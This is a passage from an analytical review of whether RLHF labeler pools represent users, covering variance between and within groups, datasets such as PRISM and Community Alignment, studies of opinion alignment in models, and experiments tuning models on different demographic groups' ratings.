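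Verhoeven and colleagues also tested a balanced English-language part of Community Alignment, the dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. In this part, which had about 770 labelers, the reward model did much worse on new comparisons from people with no more than a secondary education. The random selections would normally have included other people from this group, so the model had some chance to learn their preferences.

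These labelers did not differ from the others in English proficiency or in the subjects they discussed. But the project recruited nearly all of them in a second round, meant to include more people with less education. The cause could be their education, the different recruitment or both. The finding also relies on a statistical model that explained only 38% of the variation in the predictions for new comparisons, and on PRISM, labelers' characteristics mattered only modestly. Still, it is a reason for caution about the InstructGPT tests, in which every labeler came from the same two vendors. If recruiting differently within one project can produce people whose choices are harder to predict, success with another group of freelancers is weak evidence about users who would never apply for such work.

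Labelers may appear to agree if the answers they compare are too similar, even if the labelers themselves are diverse. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that standard training methods struggle to learn differences in values from PRISM because its candidate answers are too alike. Suppose two populations disagree about whether adult children should live with their aging parents. If both answers recommend independence, people from both populations may choose the clearer one. A reward model trained on one population will then seem to work for the other, despite their disagreement.

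PRISM also has only one labeler for each prompt, so it can't show directly whether two people would choose the same answer. Community Alignment has at least ten labelers for each of 2,582 prompts. Ten labelers form 45 pairs, so researchers can compare agreement within a group to agreement between groups on the same outputs.

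## How much do preferences differ between groups of people?

Two labelers can choose different outputs because their groups hold different views, because they differ as individuals, or because neither has a settled view and might choose differently tomorrow. A developer that wants its labelers to match its users needs to know how much each cause contributes. If groups differ, it should recruit from all of them. If the differences are mostly between individuals, it needs more people but can worry less about their backgrounds. If people have no settled view, recruiting won't help much, and the developer needs to ask better questions.

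### What a gap between two groups means

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are religious, and 60% of them like a spiritual answer to a question about grief, compared with 40% of the other users. The gap of 20 points sounds large, but people within each group still disagree almost as much as people in the whole population. The variance of their choices has two parts:

total variance = variance between the group averages + average variance within the groups

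For a yes-or-no choice, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes. Half of all users like the spiritual answer, so the total variance is 0.25. The variance within each group is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The remaining 0.01, or 4% of the total, is variance between the groups. When two groups are the same size and the population splits evenly, the fraction of variance between groups is the square of the difference between their values of p.

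| Support in the two groups | Share of variance between groups | Correct guesses about a person from her group |
|---|---|---|
| 52% and 48% | 0.16% | 52% |
| 60% and 40% | 4% | 60% |
| 75% and 25% | 25% | 75% |
| 90% and 10% | 64% | 90% |

A labeler's group may predict little about her own choice and still bias the pool when a developer hires too many people like her. If 90% of the labelers are religious instead of half, support for the spiritual answer rises from 50% to 58%. If the gap between the groups were only 4 points, the same imbalance would raise support by less than 2 points.

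### Fifteen thousand people in five countries

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the best evidence on national differences comes from a survey of 15,000 people recruited by the polling company YouGov in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample matched the country's population by age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched it by race. The survey was separate from the Community Alignment dataset, which came from 3,603 hired labelers.

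The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Each prompt had four answers: two that expressed opposite values, one balanced answer, and a default answer from Meta's model Llama 3.3. Participants saw 20 prompts, translated where necessary, and chose their favorite answer to each.

Most of the prompts tested two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One contrasts traditional and religious values with secular, rational ones. The other contrasts survival values, which stress economic and physical security, with self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. On the first dimension, a traditional answer counted as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular one as 1, and each person's score was the average of their choices. The second dimension was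 scored the same way.

The scores clustered around the balanced answer, but every country had many people in each of the four combinations of values, such as traditional values with self-expression. National populations therefore overlap heavily, and knowing that a user is Italian barely helps predict which answer she will want.

Chance accounts for some of this spread. About 42 of the 60 prompts tested these two dimensions, so a participant saw about seven prompts for each if the prompts were divided evenly. Even if every participant were equally likely to pick each of the three prepared answers, most of their scores would still be spread between 0.2 and 0.8. The survey shows that people in all five countries often choose answers from both ends of each scale, but it is weaker evidence of how much individuals differ in any lasting way. The researchers also wrote the answers to bring out differences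 in values, so a developer comparing ordinary outputs would probably see less disagreement.

### When all the outputs are alike

The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to classify the values in their answers. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular side of one scale and the self-expression side of the other. Only 41% of the participants' scores fell in that region.

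This affects preference data because developers usually produce the answers for a comparison by sampling several times from one or more models. When the researchers sampled sets of four answers this way, only about 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer, and about 30% contained one expressing survival values. A widow who asks how to cope with her loss, for example, might want an answer that mentions her faith. If all four answers are secular and she picks the kindest, the dataset will record her preference for kindness but not her wish for a religious answer.

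Measured differences between groups can be much smaller when few of the answer sets include an option the groups disagree about. Suppose two populations differ by 60 percentage points in how often they choose a traditional answer when there is one, and otherwise make the same choices. If only 15% of the sets contain a traditional answer, the average gap across the dataset is 9 points.

Making the sampling more random didn't reliably produce a wider range of values. The researchers got a wider range with a simpler method, telling one model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes a second of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer to 53%. In the example above, the measured gap would rise from 9 points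 to 36.

To test the effect on training, the researchers took the prompts from PRISM and replaced its labelers with GPT-4o, which chose whichever answer better expressed a particular value. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, expressed that value better than their starting versions only slightly more often than chance. Models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied answers did so about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the results, so these rates don't measure how well a model would satisfy real people with those values. But GPT-4o was the labeler in every test, so the improvement must have come from the answers it was given.

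### Small groups inside large datasets

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) presents its data as a resource for studying disagreement. Labelers first described their backgrounds and what they wanted from a language model, then held 8,011 conversations and scored 68,371 outputs. The researchers sought controversial topics on which they expected cultures to differ, and linked every score to an anonymized profile of the labeler.

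| | PRISM | Community Alignment | YouGov survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 | 15,000 |
| People in balanced samples | 473, in the US and UK | 2,215, in five countries | all |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% | most, in four of the five countries |
| Typical choices per person | 19 | 67 | 20 |
| People per prompt | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts | about 5,000 |

PRISM's labelers came from 75 countries, though all of them spoke English. Outside the two census-matched samples, there were only about 1,030 people, an average of 14 per country. With 14 people drawn at random, the margin of error on an evenly divided question is about 26 percentage points. PRISM can therefore show that people disagree, but not what people in most of those countries prefer.

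Community Alignment covers fewer countries in more depth. The researchers balanced part of the dataset by age, gender and ethnicity, but they hired everyone through a labeling platform. The people in the balanced part therefore resemble their countries' populations on those three characteristics but, unlike most people, label data for pay. An earlier dataset, DICES, also has several people judge each conversation, but *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* notes that they rated safety rather than general preferences.

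### Correctness, style and contested values

How much groups differ depends heavily on the task. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 110 works on disagreement among labelers and reports that demographic characteristics don't consistently explain how people judge whether two words are similar, whether a sentence is positive, or whether one sentence follows from another. These tasks are simpler than checking a long answer, but they are the closest available guide to how people judge whether an output is correct or followed an instruction. On such questions, most of the variation is probably between individuals rather than groups, and a good deal of it is error.

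There are exceptions when a judgment requires local knowledge. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) describes earlier research in which labelers in the United States and India drew different inferences from texts about culture. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which community members interpreted gang-related language differently from academics. On such questions, a few insiders can correct the rest of the pool, as with the joke about confession.

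There is much less evidence on style preferences. Xu and Jurgens report that personality traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness are associated with more lenient ratings. Agreeable people exist in every country and age group, so this variation is mainly between individuals. But there is no good basis for estimating how much of the variation in preferences for length, warmth or formatting is between groups.

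Groups differ most clearly in how they rate offensive language. Zhang and Çöltekin cite findings that conservative labelers are more likely than others to rate African American English as toxic, and that white and non-white labelers rate racist language differently. But Xu and Jurgens report that people's moral values influenced what they found offensive more than their region or culture did. In the YouGov survey, too, every country had people with very different values.

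### Nearly identical averages on social advice

A Google-led study found almost no differences between demographic groups. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 550 people on 2,262 short dilemmas, with ten people judging each. In one dilemma, a manager who fears layoffs asks whether to admit this to an equally worried team. Nine of the ten people advised the manager to hide the fear.

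The dilemmas came from psychological questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. Each dilemma offered two actions, one that expressed the trait and one that went against it. The researchers compared how often each group chose the action that expressed the trait.

- By nationality, the largest gap was 4 points. People from England chose the action expressing emotion regulation 50% of the time, and Americans 46%.
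- By age, the largest gap was 6 points. People under 35 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, and those aged 45 to 54 chose it 41% of the time.
- Men and women never differed by more than 2 points.

Gaps this small account for less than half a percent of the variance. If the gaps were this small for model outputs in general, hiring too many young people or Americans would hardly change the average preference.

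The sample limits how widely this result applies. People from the United States or England gave about 93% of the ratings. The comparison treats all other nationalities as a single group and doesn't include religion, education or politics. Taubenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they need a wider range of cultures.

Averaging also hides disagreements that run in opposite directions. Suppose Americans advise people to confront a colleague but defer to a parent, while the English advise the reverse. Both would choose the assertive action half the time, so their averages would match even though they disagreed about every dilemma. Only about five people from each country judged each dilemma, so the margin of error for each country would be over 40 points, too wide to detect the disagreement from a single dilemma. The study is good evidence against broad generalizations, such as that young people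 give more impulsive advice, but it doesn't rule out large differences over particular situations.

### Can a labeler's background predict her ratings?

A stricter test is whether a model predicts individual ratings better when it knows who gave them. Zhang and Çöltekin describe a 2023 experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues, who tried to predict which comments people would call toxic. For one characteristic at a time, such as age, their model had a separate component for each group. It did no better than a model without this information or one that assigned people to groups at random. Orlikowski and colleagues concluded that demographics didn't explain the labelers' behavior.

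Zhang and Çöltekin reached a different conclusion from the same toxicity data by combining eight of the labelers' characteristics in one model, including education, politics, income and the importance of religion. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the toxic labels without too many false alarms. A model that learned each labeler's habits without demographic data scored 0.54, and theirs scored 0.65. On a hate speech dataset, the scores were 0.61 and 0.73.

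Being young, religious and conservative may together shape a person's view of an insult in ways that none of these characteristics predicts separately. But a detailed profile can also identify an individual. The hate speech data recorded seven characteristics. With only four categories for each, there would be 16,384 possible profiles, about seven times the number of labelers, so many labelers would probably have a unique profile. Nearly all the labelers in the hate speech test were also in the training data, so the model could have learned that one person with a particular profile calls most things hateful, and used that to predict the same person's labels in the test.

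The model without demographics was also at a disadvantage because it needed a separate component for every labeler, and most labelers had supplied few ratings. A better test of whether groups share views would use only new labelers and check whether real profiles predict ratings better than shuffled ones. About a third of the labelers in the toxicity test were new, but the main score combines them with the rest.

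All of these ratings concern whether a text is hateful or toxic, and groups differ most on this kind of question. If demographics predict individuals' answers poorly even there, they are unlikely to predict who will prefer a shorter recipe.

### The same person, asked twice

Some disagreement comes from individuals answering the same question inconsistently, rather than from differences between people. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which labelers answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If every question has two possible answers and people slip at random, a 25% rate of changed answers means that each answer differs from the person's usual one about 15% of the time.

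At that error rate, two people with the same preferences would agree on only 75% of questions. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the four tasks didn't involve comparing chatbot outputs, but inconsistent answers could explain much of the disagreement among those labelers. These errors also make groups look more alike, so a true gap of 20 points between two groups would appear as 14.

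In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistent scores in PRISM. They used software that measures similarity of meaning to find cases where one labeler had scored nearly the same prompt twice. In 136 of 683 pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, which the paper counted as inconsistent. But only 65 of those 136 pairs involved the same answer, and a labeler may have good reason to score two different answers differently. The paper also gives a rate of about 55% for a much larger set of pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the 20%.

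The most informative cases are 44 pairs in which a labeler gave different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The researchers sorted these by hand.

| Explanation | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | a routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| An opinion formed on the spot | 14 | a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
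| Confusion or inattention | 4 | a reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled opinion | 1 | agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues selected these pairs for their inconsistency, so the pairs can't show how common each explanation is in preference data. Their explanations are also interpretations. PRISM's labelers scored several answers to a prompt together, so a plain greeting might deserve a high score beside a rude one and a low score beside a warmer one, and the scores would then express a real preference as a ranking. The reply about Kanye West is both balanced and evasive, so someone who cares about balance and candor could score it differently depending on what the conversation had been about. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such answers contain some information. They say that if a person chooses an output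 in 75% of settings, training on that weak preference can be reasonable.

They also tested whether wording affects judgments, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. Three pairs of prompts made what one researcher judged to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a labeler's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One labeler gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. She may have had a reason, since one version mentioned ignoring alarms and the other maximizing power output, and she may have pictured a saboteur in one case and an engineer in the other.

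Consistent answers can mislead too. If people in one country take "helpful" to mean informative and people in another take it to mean comforting, each group may give the same answers every time, so repeating the questions would not reveal the misunderstanding.

### What happened when the inconsistent labelers were left out

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This result relies on a different measure of inconsistency, with no repeated or reworded prompts. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each labeler with at least five ratings in a theme, they calculated

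inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of her ratings

where the random sets are as large as the theme's set. A ratio near 1 means that her ratings within a theme are as scattered as her ratings in general. A ratio well below 1 means that she treats prompts on the same theme alike.

The researchers then split the labelers at the median, so half of the pool counted as "inconsistent." The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. In simulations, five labelers at a time voted on each prompt, with 50 points as the line between harmless and harmful. When only the more consistent half voted, 17 verdicts differed from those of the whole pool. When only the less consistent half voted, 11 did. These counts appear in an appendix that doesn't connect them to the 18.6% figure. If that figure combines both counts,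 leaving out the inconsistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts.

A more basic problem is that a careful labeler can have a high ratio. Suppose one person gives 70 to 80 points to every prompt about privacy, from a question about where a chief executive studied to a request for a stranger's home address. Another gives 5 points to the question and 95 to the request. The second person's ratings vary far more, so she counts as less consistent, although she might give the same scores next month. The measure can't distinguish her real, context-dependent preference from carelessness.

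The measure may also make permissive people in particular look inconsistent. A strict labeler rates almost every prompt about self-harm near 100, so her ratings within that theme vary little, while a permissive labeler gives high ratings only to the worst prompts, so hers vary more. Comparing this variation with each person's overall variation doesn't solve the problem, because both people's other ratings include plenty of harmless prompts. This bias could explain much of the strong negative correlation (−0.65) between inconsistency and average harm rating.

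Asking the same people the same questions again would help settle the matter. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. Until someone does this for harm ratings, removing labelers with high ratios risks removing a point of view. Checking the pool's demographics probably wouldn't reveal the loss, since age, gender, race, education and politics explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency among the 97 labelers the researchers analyzed.

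## Do trained models show the marks of the people who rated them?

If groups of people prefer different answers, a model tuned on one group's judgments may resemble that group. Researchers can look for this resemblance by giving a model an opinion survey and comparing its answers with those of people whose age, politics and income are on record. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center's American surveys to compare nine models with 60 groups of Americans. The models came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and some had been tuned while others had not.

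### Measuring the distance between a model and a group

A model assigns a probability to each option, so its answer to one question resembles the percentages in a poll. Santurkar and colleagues compared the two sets of percentages with a measure called the 1-Wasserstein distance. It counts how much probability has to move to turn one set into the other, multiplied by how many steps along the scale it has to travel. The similarity score is the average over all questions of

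similarity = 1 − W/(N − 1)

where W is the distance and N the number of options. A score of 1 means that the percentages are identical, and 0 means that the model and the group are at opposite ends of the scale.

Suppose 40% of people answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not too much" and 10% "not at all", while the model puts all its probability on "a great deal". To match the people, 30% of the model's probability has to move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps, which makes W equal to 1 and the similarity 0.67. A model that expressed no opinion, giving every option 25%, would score higher, at 0.83.

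| Group | davinci, before tuning | text-davinci-003, tuned with RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model scored lower with every group. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, while real groups are divided, so it lost points even when it chose a group's favorite answer. The lower scores therefore don't show that tuning gave it unpopular views. The much smaller untuned model ada would have the highest score in all five rows, which is hard to explain if the score mainly measures knowledge of public opinion.

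The ranking of groups by how close the model is to them is better evidence. Before tuning, the model was closest to moderates and people with low incomes. After tuning, it was closest to liberals and people with high incomes, and the gap in closeness between liberals and the very conservative grew from 0.002 to 0.060.

Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resembled InstructGPT's labelers, who were mostly young and well educated. They add in a footnote that this resemblance doesn't show who supplied the feedback, because OpenAI has not published the data behind its commercial models.

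The resemblance is also incomplete. Every model in the study matched people aged 65 and over poorly, including those that had received no human feedback, so a shortage of older labelers can't be the whole cause. OpenAI published nothing about its labelers' politics, and few freelancers in Bangladesh or the Philippines earn $100,000 a year. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the same groups as the untuned ones, so tuning on human feedback doesn't always produce the shift that appeared in OpenAI's models.

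### Which countries do models resemble?

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to other countries, using 2,556 questions from two international surveys. They tested an Anthropic model tuned with RLHF and with Constitutional AI, a method that relies on written principles. Its answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

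Most of the human feedback for this model came from North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. Most of the pre-training text was in English, so both the labelers and the text could have shifted the model toward American opinion. Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of RLHF training and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. If the labelers were the main cause, more training on their choices should have made a difference. The researchers mention this result only in a footnote, but it is some of the paper's most direct evidence about the labelers' influence.

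The model's answers could differ greatly even from those of the most similar country. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41% of Americans chose the economy, while the model gave that answer a probability of about 1%.

These models are old, but the 21 models in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* lean toward secular and self-expression values, which suggests that newer models have a similar slant. Several developers made those 21 models, probably using different pools of labelers, so one company's choice of labelers is unlikely to explain the slant they share.

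Multiple-choice surveys are a limited guide to how a model treats its users. Santurkar and colleagues say it is an open question whether a model's lean in survey answers also appears in conversation. The models they tested refused to answer only about 1% to 2% of the time, although developers had encouraged tuned models to avoid taking sides on contentious subjects. When Durmus and colleagues asked about sex between unmarried adults, their model picked "depends on the situation", then added that, as an AI system, it did not make moral judgments. The survey score counts this answer as an opinion, but a user might reasonably take it as a refusal.

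The surveys also leave out most of what labelers judge. They can show whether a model's answers about immigration resemble those of Americans, but not whether its cover letters suit American employers better than Kenyan ones.

### Dialects, languages and opinions before and after tuning

Comparing a model with its own earlier versions holds the pre-training text constant. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) did this for four chat models built on Llama 2 or Mistral. For three of them, they could also test the version trained on example answers but not yet tuned on preferences.

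Researchers tested how models handle English dialects using transcripts of a guessing game. One player gives hints until the other guesses a secret word, and the model must supply that word from a transcript that stops just before the correct guess. Before tuning, the Llama-based models succeeded about 5% of the time and the Mistral-based models about 8%, with little difference between American, Nigerian and Indian players. Training on example answers improved results for all three dialects, but by different amounts.

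| Model trained from Mistral on example answers | American English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 points | +20.3 points | +15.2 points |
| OpenChat | +36.3 points | +27.9 points | +20.3 points |

Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Most of that growth happened before the models were trained on any preference data. Preference tuning had a much smaller effect, though in one model, Zephyr, it significantly improved the results for American English. Changing only who ranks the outputs would therefore not address the stage where most of the gap arose.

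The results for languages also depended on the example answers. About 13% of those used for the model Tülu were not in English, though its developers intended to build an English assistant. Tülu improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages that Ryan and colleagues tested. On a second task, finding the answer to a question in a passage, all four chat models got worse in Bengali. Tülu's training set had only 71 Bengali examples out of more than 1.3 million, and Zephyr's had none. InstructGPT's pool included several Bangladeshis, but they worked almost entirely in English, so they would have done little for users who write in Bengali.

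Ryan and colleagues compared models' opinions with people's answers to 245 international survey questions in seven countries. Before tuning, Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion. After tuning, it was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. It was already closer to American opinion than to Jordanian or Chinese opinion, and tuning widened the gap from 0.3 to 4.5 points for Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 points for China. The other three chat models moved in the same direction. The gap between American opinion and German or Australian opinion did not change significantly for any of the models.

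However, only Llama 2 Chat was trained on human preference data. The other three were trained on comparisons made by GPT-4, and they still moved toward American opinion. GPT-4 was itself trained on human feedback, so its comparisons may reflect its labelers' preferences, but the shift can't be traced to any particular group of workers.

In the same study, one reward model's preferences did not carry over to the model it tuned. The researchers answered each of 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag, with the name of each of 181 countries. The reward model for the chatbot Starling gave the United States a better average rank than 99.4% of the others, and its ranking closely matched how Americans rate foreign countries in Gallup polls. Starling's own ranking instead stayed close to that of the untuned Mistral.

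Ryan and colleagues suggest that few of the tuning prompts called for comparing countries, so the reward model's scores for countries rarely affected the training. The choice of prompts therefore limits which of a labeler's preferences can influence the model. A preference for bulleted lists can affect almost any answer, but a preference for Canada matters only if the prompts call for comparing countries.

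### Did "delve" come from the labelers' English?

The best-known claim about labelers' influence concerns vocabulary. After ChatGPT appeared, words such as "delve" and "intricate" became much more common in scientific abstracts. In 2024, Alex Hern of *The Guardian* suggested that African labelers, such as Nigerians, might use "delve" more often and have passed the habit on to the model.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused and that had spread in biomedical abstracts since 2020. They searched the International Corpus of English, a collection of samples from different countries, and found no sign that the words were especially common in any variety of English.

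That counts against the regional explanation but doesn't rule it out, because most of the national samples contain only about a million words. If one variety of English used "delve" five times per million words and another ten times, samples of this size would often fail to show a clear difference. Labelers might also reward a word because it sounds educated, even if they seldom use it themselves.

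Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts, one of which contained several words that language models overuse. Overall, participants showed no significant preference. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they chose the version without the overused words about 58% of the time. They may already have learned to associate "delve" with AI, so the result doesn't show how labelers would have reacted before ChatGPT was released.

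In a larger follow-up study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the untuned and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue nearly 10,000 abstracts. The tuned version used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the untuned version, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4. Of 32 words that other researchers had described as typical of AI writing, 28 were more common in the tuned version. The change therefore arose during post-training, but Llama's post-training included example answers and safety work as well as preference ratings.

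To test whether people prefer such words, the researchers recruited 400 participants, 90% of them in Africa, from countries in the Global South where English is widely used. The participants compared abstracts of similar length and content that differed in how many of the favored words they contained. After the researchers excluded careless and very fast responses, participants had chosen the version with more of the words in 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 comparisons.

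The paper calls this preference highly significant, but its main test treats all the choices as independent, although each person could make 20. A second analysis accounts for repeated choices by the same person and also gives 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the true figure could lie anywhere from about 49% to 55%. The paper reports this second result as significant because it compares the share with zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50%.

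A preference that small could still matter if it is real, because tuning can magnify it. But the results for individual words don't fully fit this explanation. "Nuanced" had the largest increase in the tuned Llama, yet when it appeared in the wordier version of a pair, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward think the word may have stood out and put people off.

The study also can't show that the labelers' region is responsible, because it had no comparison group from elsewhere. Juzek and Ward offer two other explanations. Labelers tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots, so the models may have picked up a younger generation's vocabulary. Alternatively, people who skim unfamiliar texts for pay may treat impressive words as a sign of quality. In that case, hurried labelers from any region would have had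 the same effect.

Others have blamed RLHF for whole sentence patterns. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) discusses models' habit of denying one description in order to assert another, and argues that labelers' rankings are probably the decisive cause. The paper acknowledges that this is an inference, since it didn't compare models before and after tuning.

### What else differs besides the labelers

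Each of these comparisons changes something besides the pool of raters. Between davinci and text-davinci-003, OpenAI added example answers, instructions to labelers, its own content policy and the labelers' choices. Ziems and colleagues point out that developers' values can also enter through the quality filters used to select training text.

Pre-training is another possible source. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) compared four small models from the Llama and Qwen families with people who had labeled offensive comments. They profiled each model using the cases where it chose a label that no human had given, then found the quarter of labelers with the most similar profiles. If a person's group made no difference, about 25% of each group would fall into that quarter.

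When Lai and colleagues built the models' profiles from three other datasets, about 22% of men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa were in the quarter most similar to the models, compared with about 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The figures were almost identical for all four models. The researchers suspect that the models share a bias from their pre-training text, but they did not test this.

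The differences may also be smaller than they look. The Sub-Saharan African group had 169 men, so chance alone could move its share by more than 6 points either way. When the researchers profiled the models on the same dataset as the labelers, the pattern changed from model to model, and this group was slightly closer than average to the largest Llama model. All the people in this comparison came from one dataset. The study shows which moderation labels four small models resemble but has no information about who tuned them.

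### Changing only who gives the feedback

A cleaner experiment tunes several copies of one model, each on the judgments of a different group, and keeps everything else as constant as possible. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers to prompts on gender-related subjects. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so that some would be offensive. Participants used a five-point scale to rate five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness.

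The researchers then tuned separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, using the same number of ratings from each group in a pair. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, and repeated the experiment with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

| Feedback compared | Quality measured | Difference between the tuned models |
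|---|---|---|
| Liberals and conservatives | emotional awareness | 5.0 points higher with liberals' ratings |
| White and Black participants | emotional awareness | 4.7 points higher with White participants' ratings |
| Women and men | toxicity | 3.4 points better with women's ratings |

This is much stronger evidence than a resemblance to survey answers, because the developer's policy and the pre-training text were the same in both cases. It supports the view that who rates the outputs can affect how a model behaves. But the prompts were all about gender, which people are more likely to disagree about than recipes or spreadsheets, so the gaps are not a fair estimate for everything a chatbot writes.

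The two groups in each comparison may also have differed in which answers they rated, not just in their values. Participants drew from the same 1,761 answers, but on average only about three people rated each one. If half of the raters were women and the researchers assigned answers at random, about a quarter of the answers with three raters would have been rated only by women or only by men. Unless the researchers matched the answers as well as the number of ratings, the women's and men's models learned partly from different texts.

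How people use a rating scale could also affect the trained model. Conservative and Black participants rated the answers higher for emotional awareness than liberal and White participants did. If one group rates nearly everything 4 or 5, its ratings give a model fewer clear contrasts to learn from. Models trained on two groups' ratings could then differ even if both groups ranked the answers in the same order.

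Raters within each group also disagreed with one another. Agreement within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like Fleiss' kappa. Because the women disagreed, tuning a model on ratings from a different sample of women could have produced a somewhat different model.

Ali and colleagues also found that the same people's ratings could produce very different models depending on how the researchers processed them. DPO reduced toxicity about eight times as much as GRPO, another training method. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote. The paper describes these technical effects as stronger than the group effects, but a relative change of 53% can't be compared directly with a difference of 5 percentage points. If majority voting had lowered toxicity by 4 points, for example, keeping every rating would have lowered it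 by about 6.

The groups in this experiment were also more extreme than any likely pool, since each model learned from one side only. If the effect grew in proportion to a group's share of the ratings, raising the share of women from half to three quarters would improve the toxicity score by less than 1 point. The same change in the share of liberals would raise emotional awareness by about 1.3 points. But tuning can turn a narrow majority into a strong preference, so the effect in a mixed pool might be larger than this estimate.

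## What can be gained by recruiting, weighting and combining judgments differently?

A developer that wants its preference data to reflect its users can recruit different labelers, have several people judge each prompt, count some judgments more than others, or change how training combines judgments. Only recruiting can add people who were missing from the pool, but the other methods make better use of existing labelers, and some cost very little.

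### Recruiting to match the users

A quota sample reserves a fixed number of places for each group. If 40% of users are under 35, a developer hiring 40 labelers keeps 16 places for people under 35 and turns away any more who apply once those places are full. For a probability sample, the developer draws names at random from a list of its users, so it knows each user's chance of selection.

Quotas correct an imbalance in the characteristics they cover, but they do little to reduce random error. Suppose users fall into two equal groups, and 60% of one group and 40% of the other like emojis. A random pool of 40 has a margin of error of 15.5 points. Filling 20 places from each group removes the variance between the groups, which is only 4% of the total, so the margin falls to 15.2 points, about the same as hiring two more people at random would achieve.

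The main weakness of quotas is that the developer still chooses whom to hire within each group. If it fills ten places for people over 50 by testing 40 candidates and keeping the ten who agree most with its researchers, the pool will match users in age but may not represent their views. Quotas work better when the screening test only rejects careless workers.

A probability sample of users tends to resemble the whole user base, even in characteristics that nobody recorded, but refusals can skew it. If 10% of users under 35 accept the work and 5% of older users do, a user base that is 40% under 35 will produce a pool that is 57% under 35. A short, well-paid task might attract more of the people who would never take a full-time labeling job.

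When tasks are short, however, training many people can take longer than the work itself. Suppose each new labeler needs two hours of instruction and each ranking takes ten minutes. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings would then take 5,500 hours. Training 40 people would add 80 hours, while training 3,300 people to rank ten prompts each would add 6,600.

That expense is easiest to justify if the labelers have authority to decide what the model does, and harder to justify if they only apply the developer's policy. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* links such authority to random or representative selection.

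### Several labelers for each prompt

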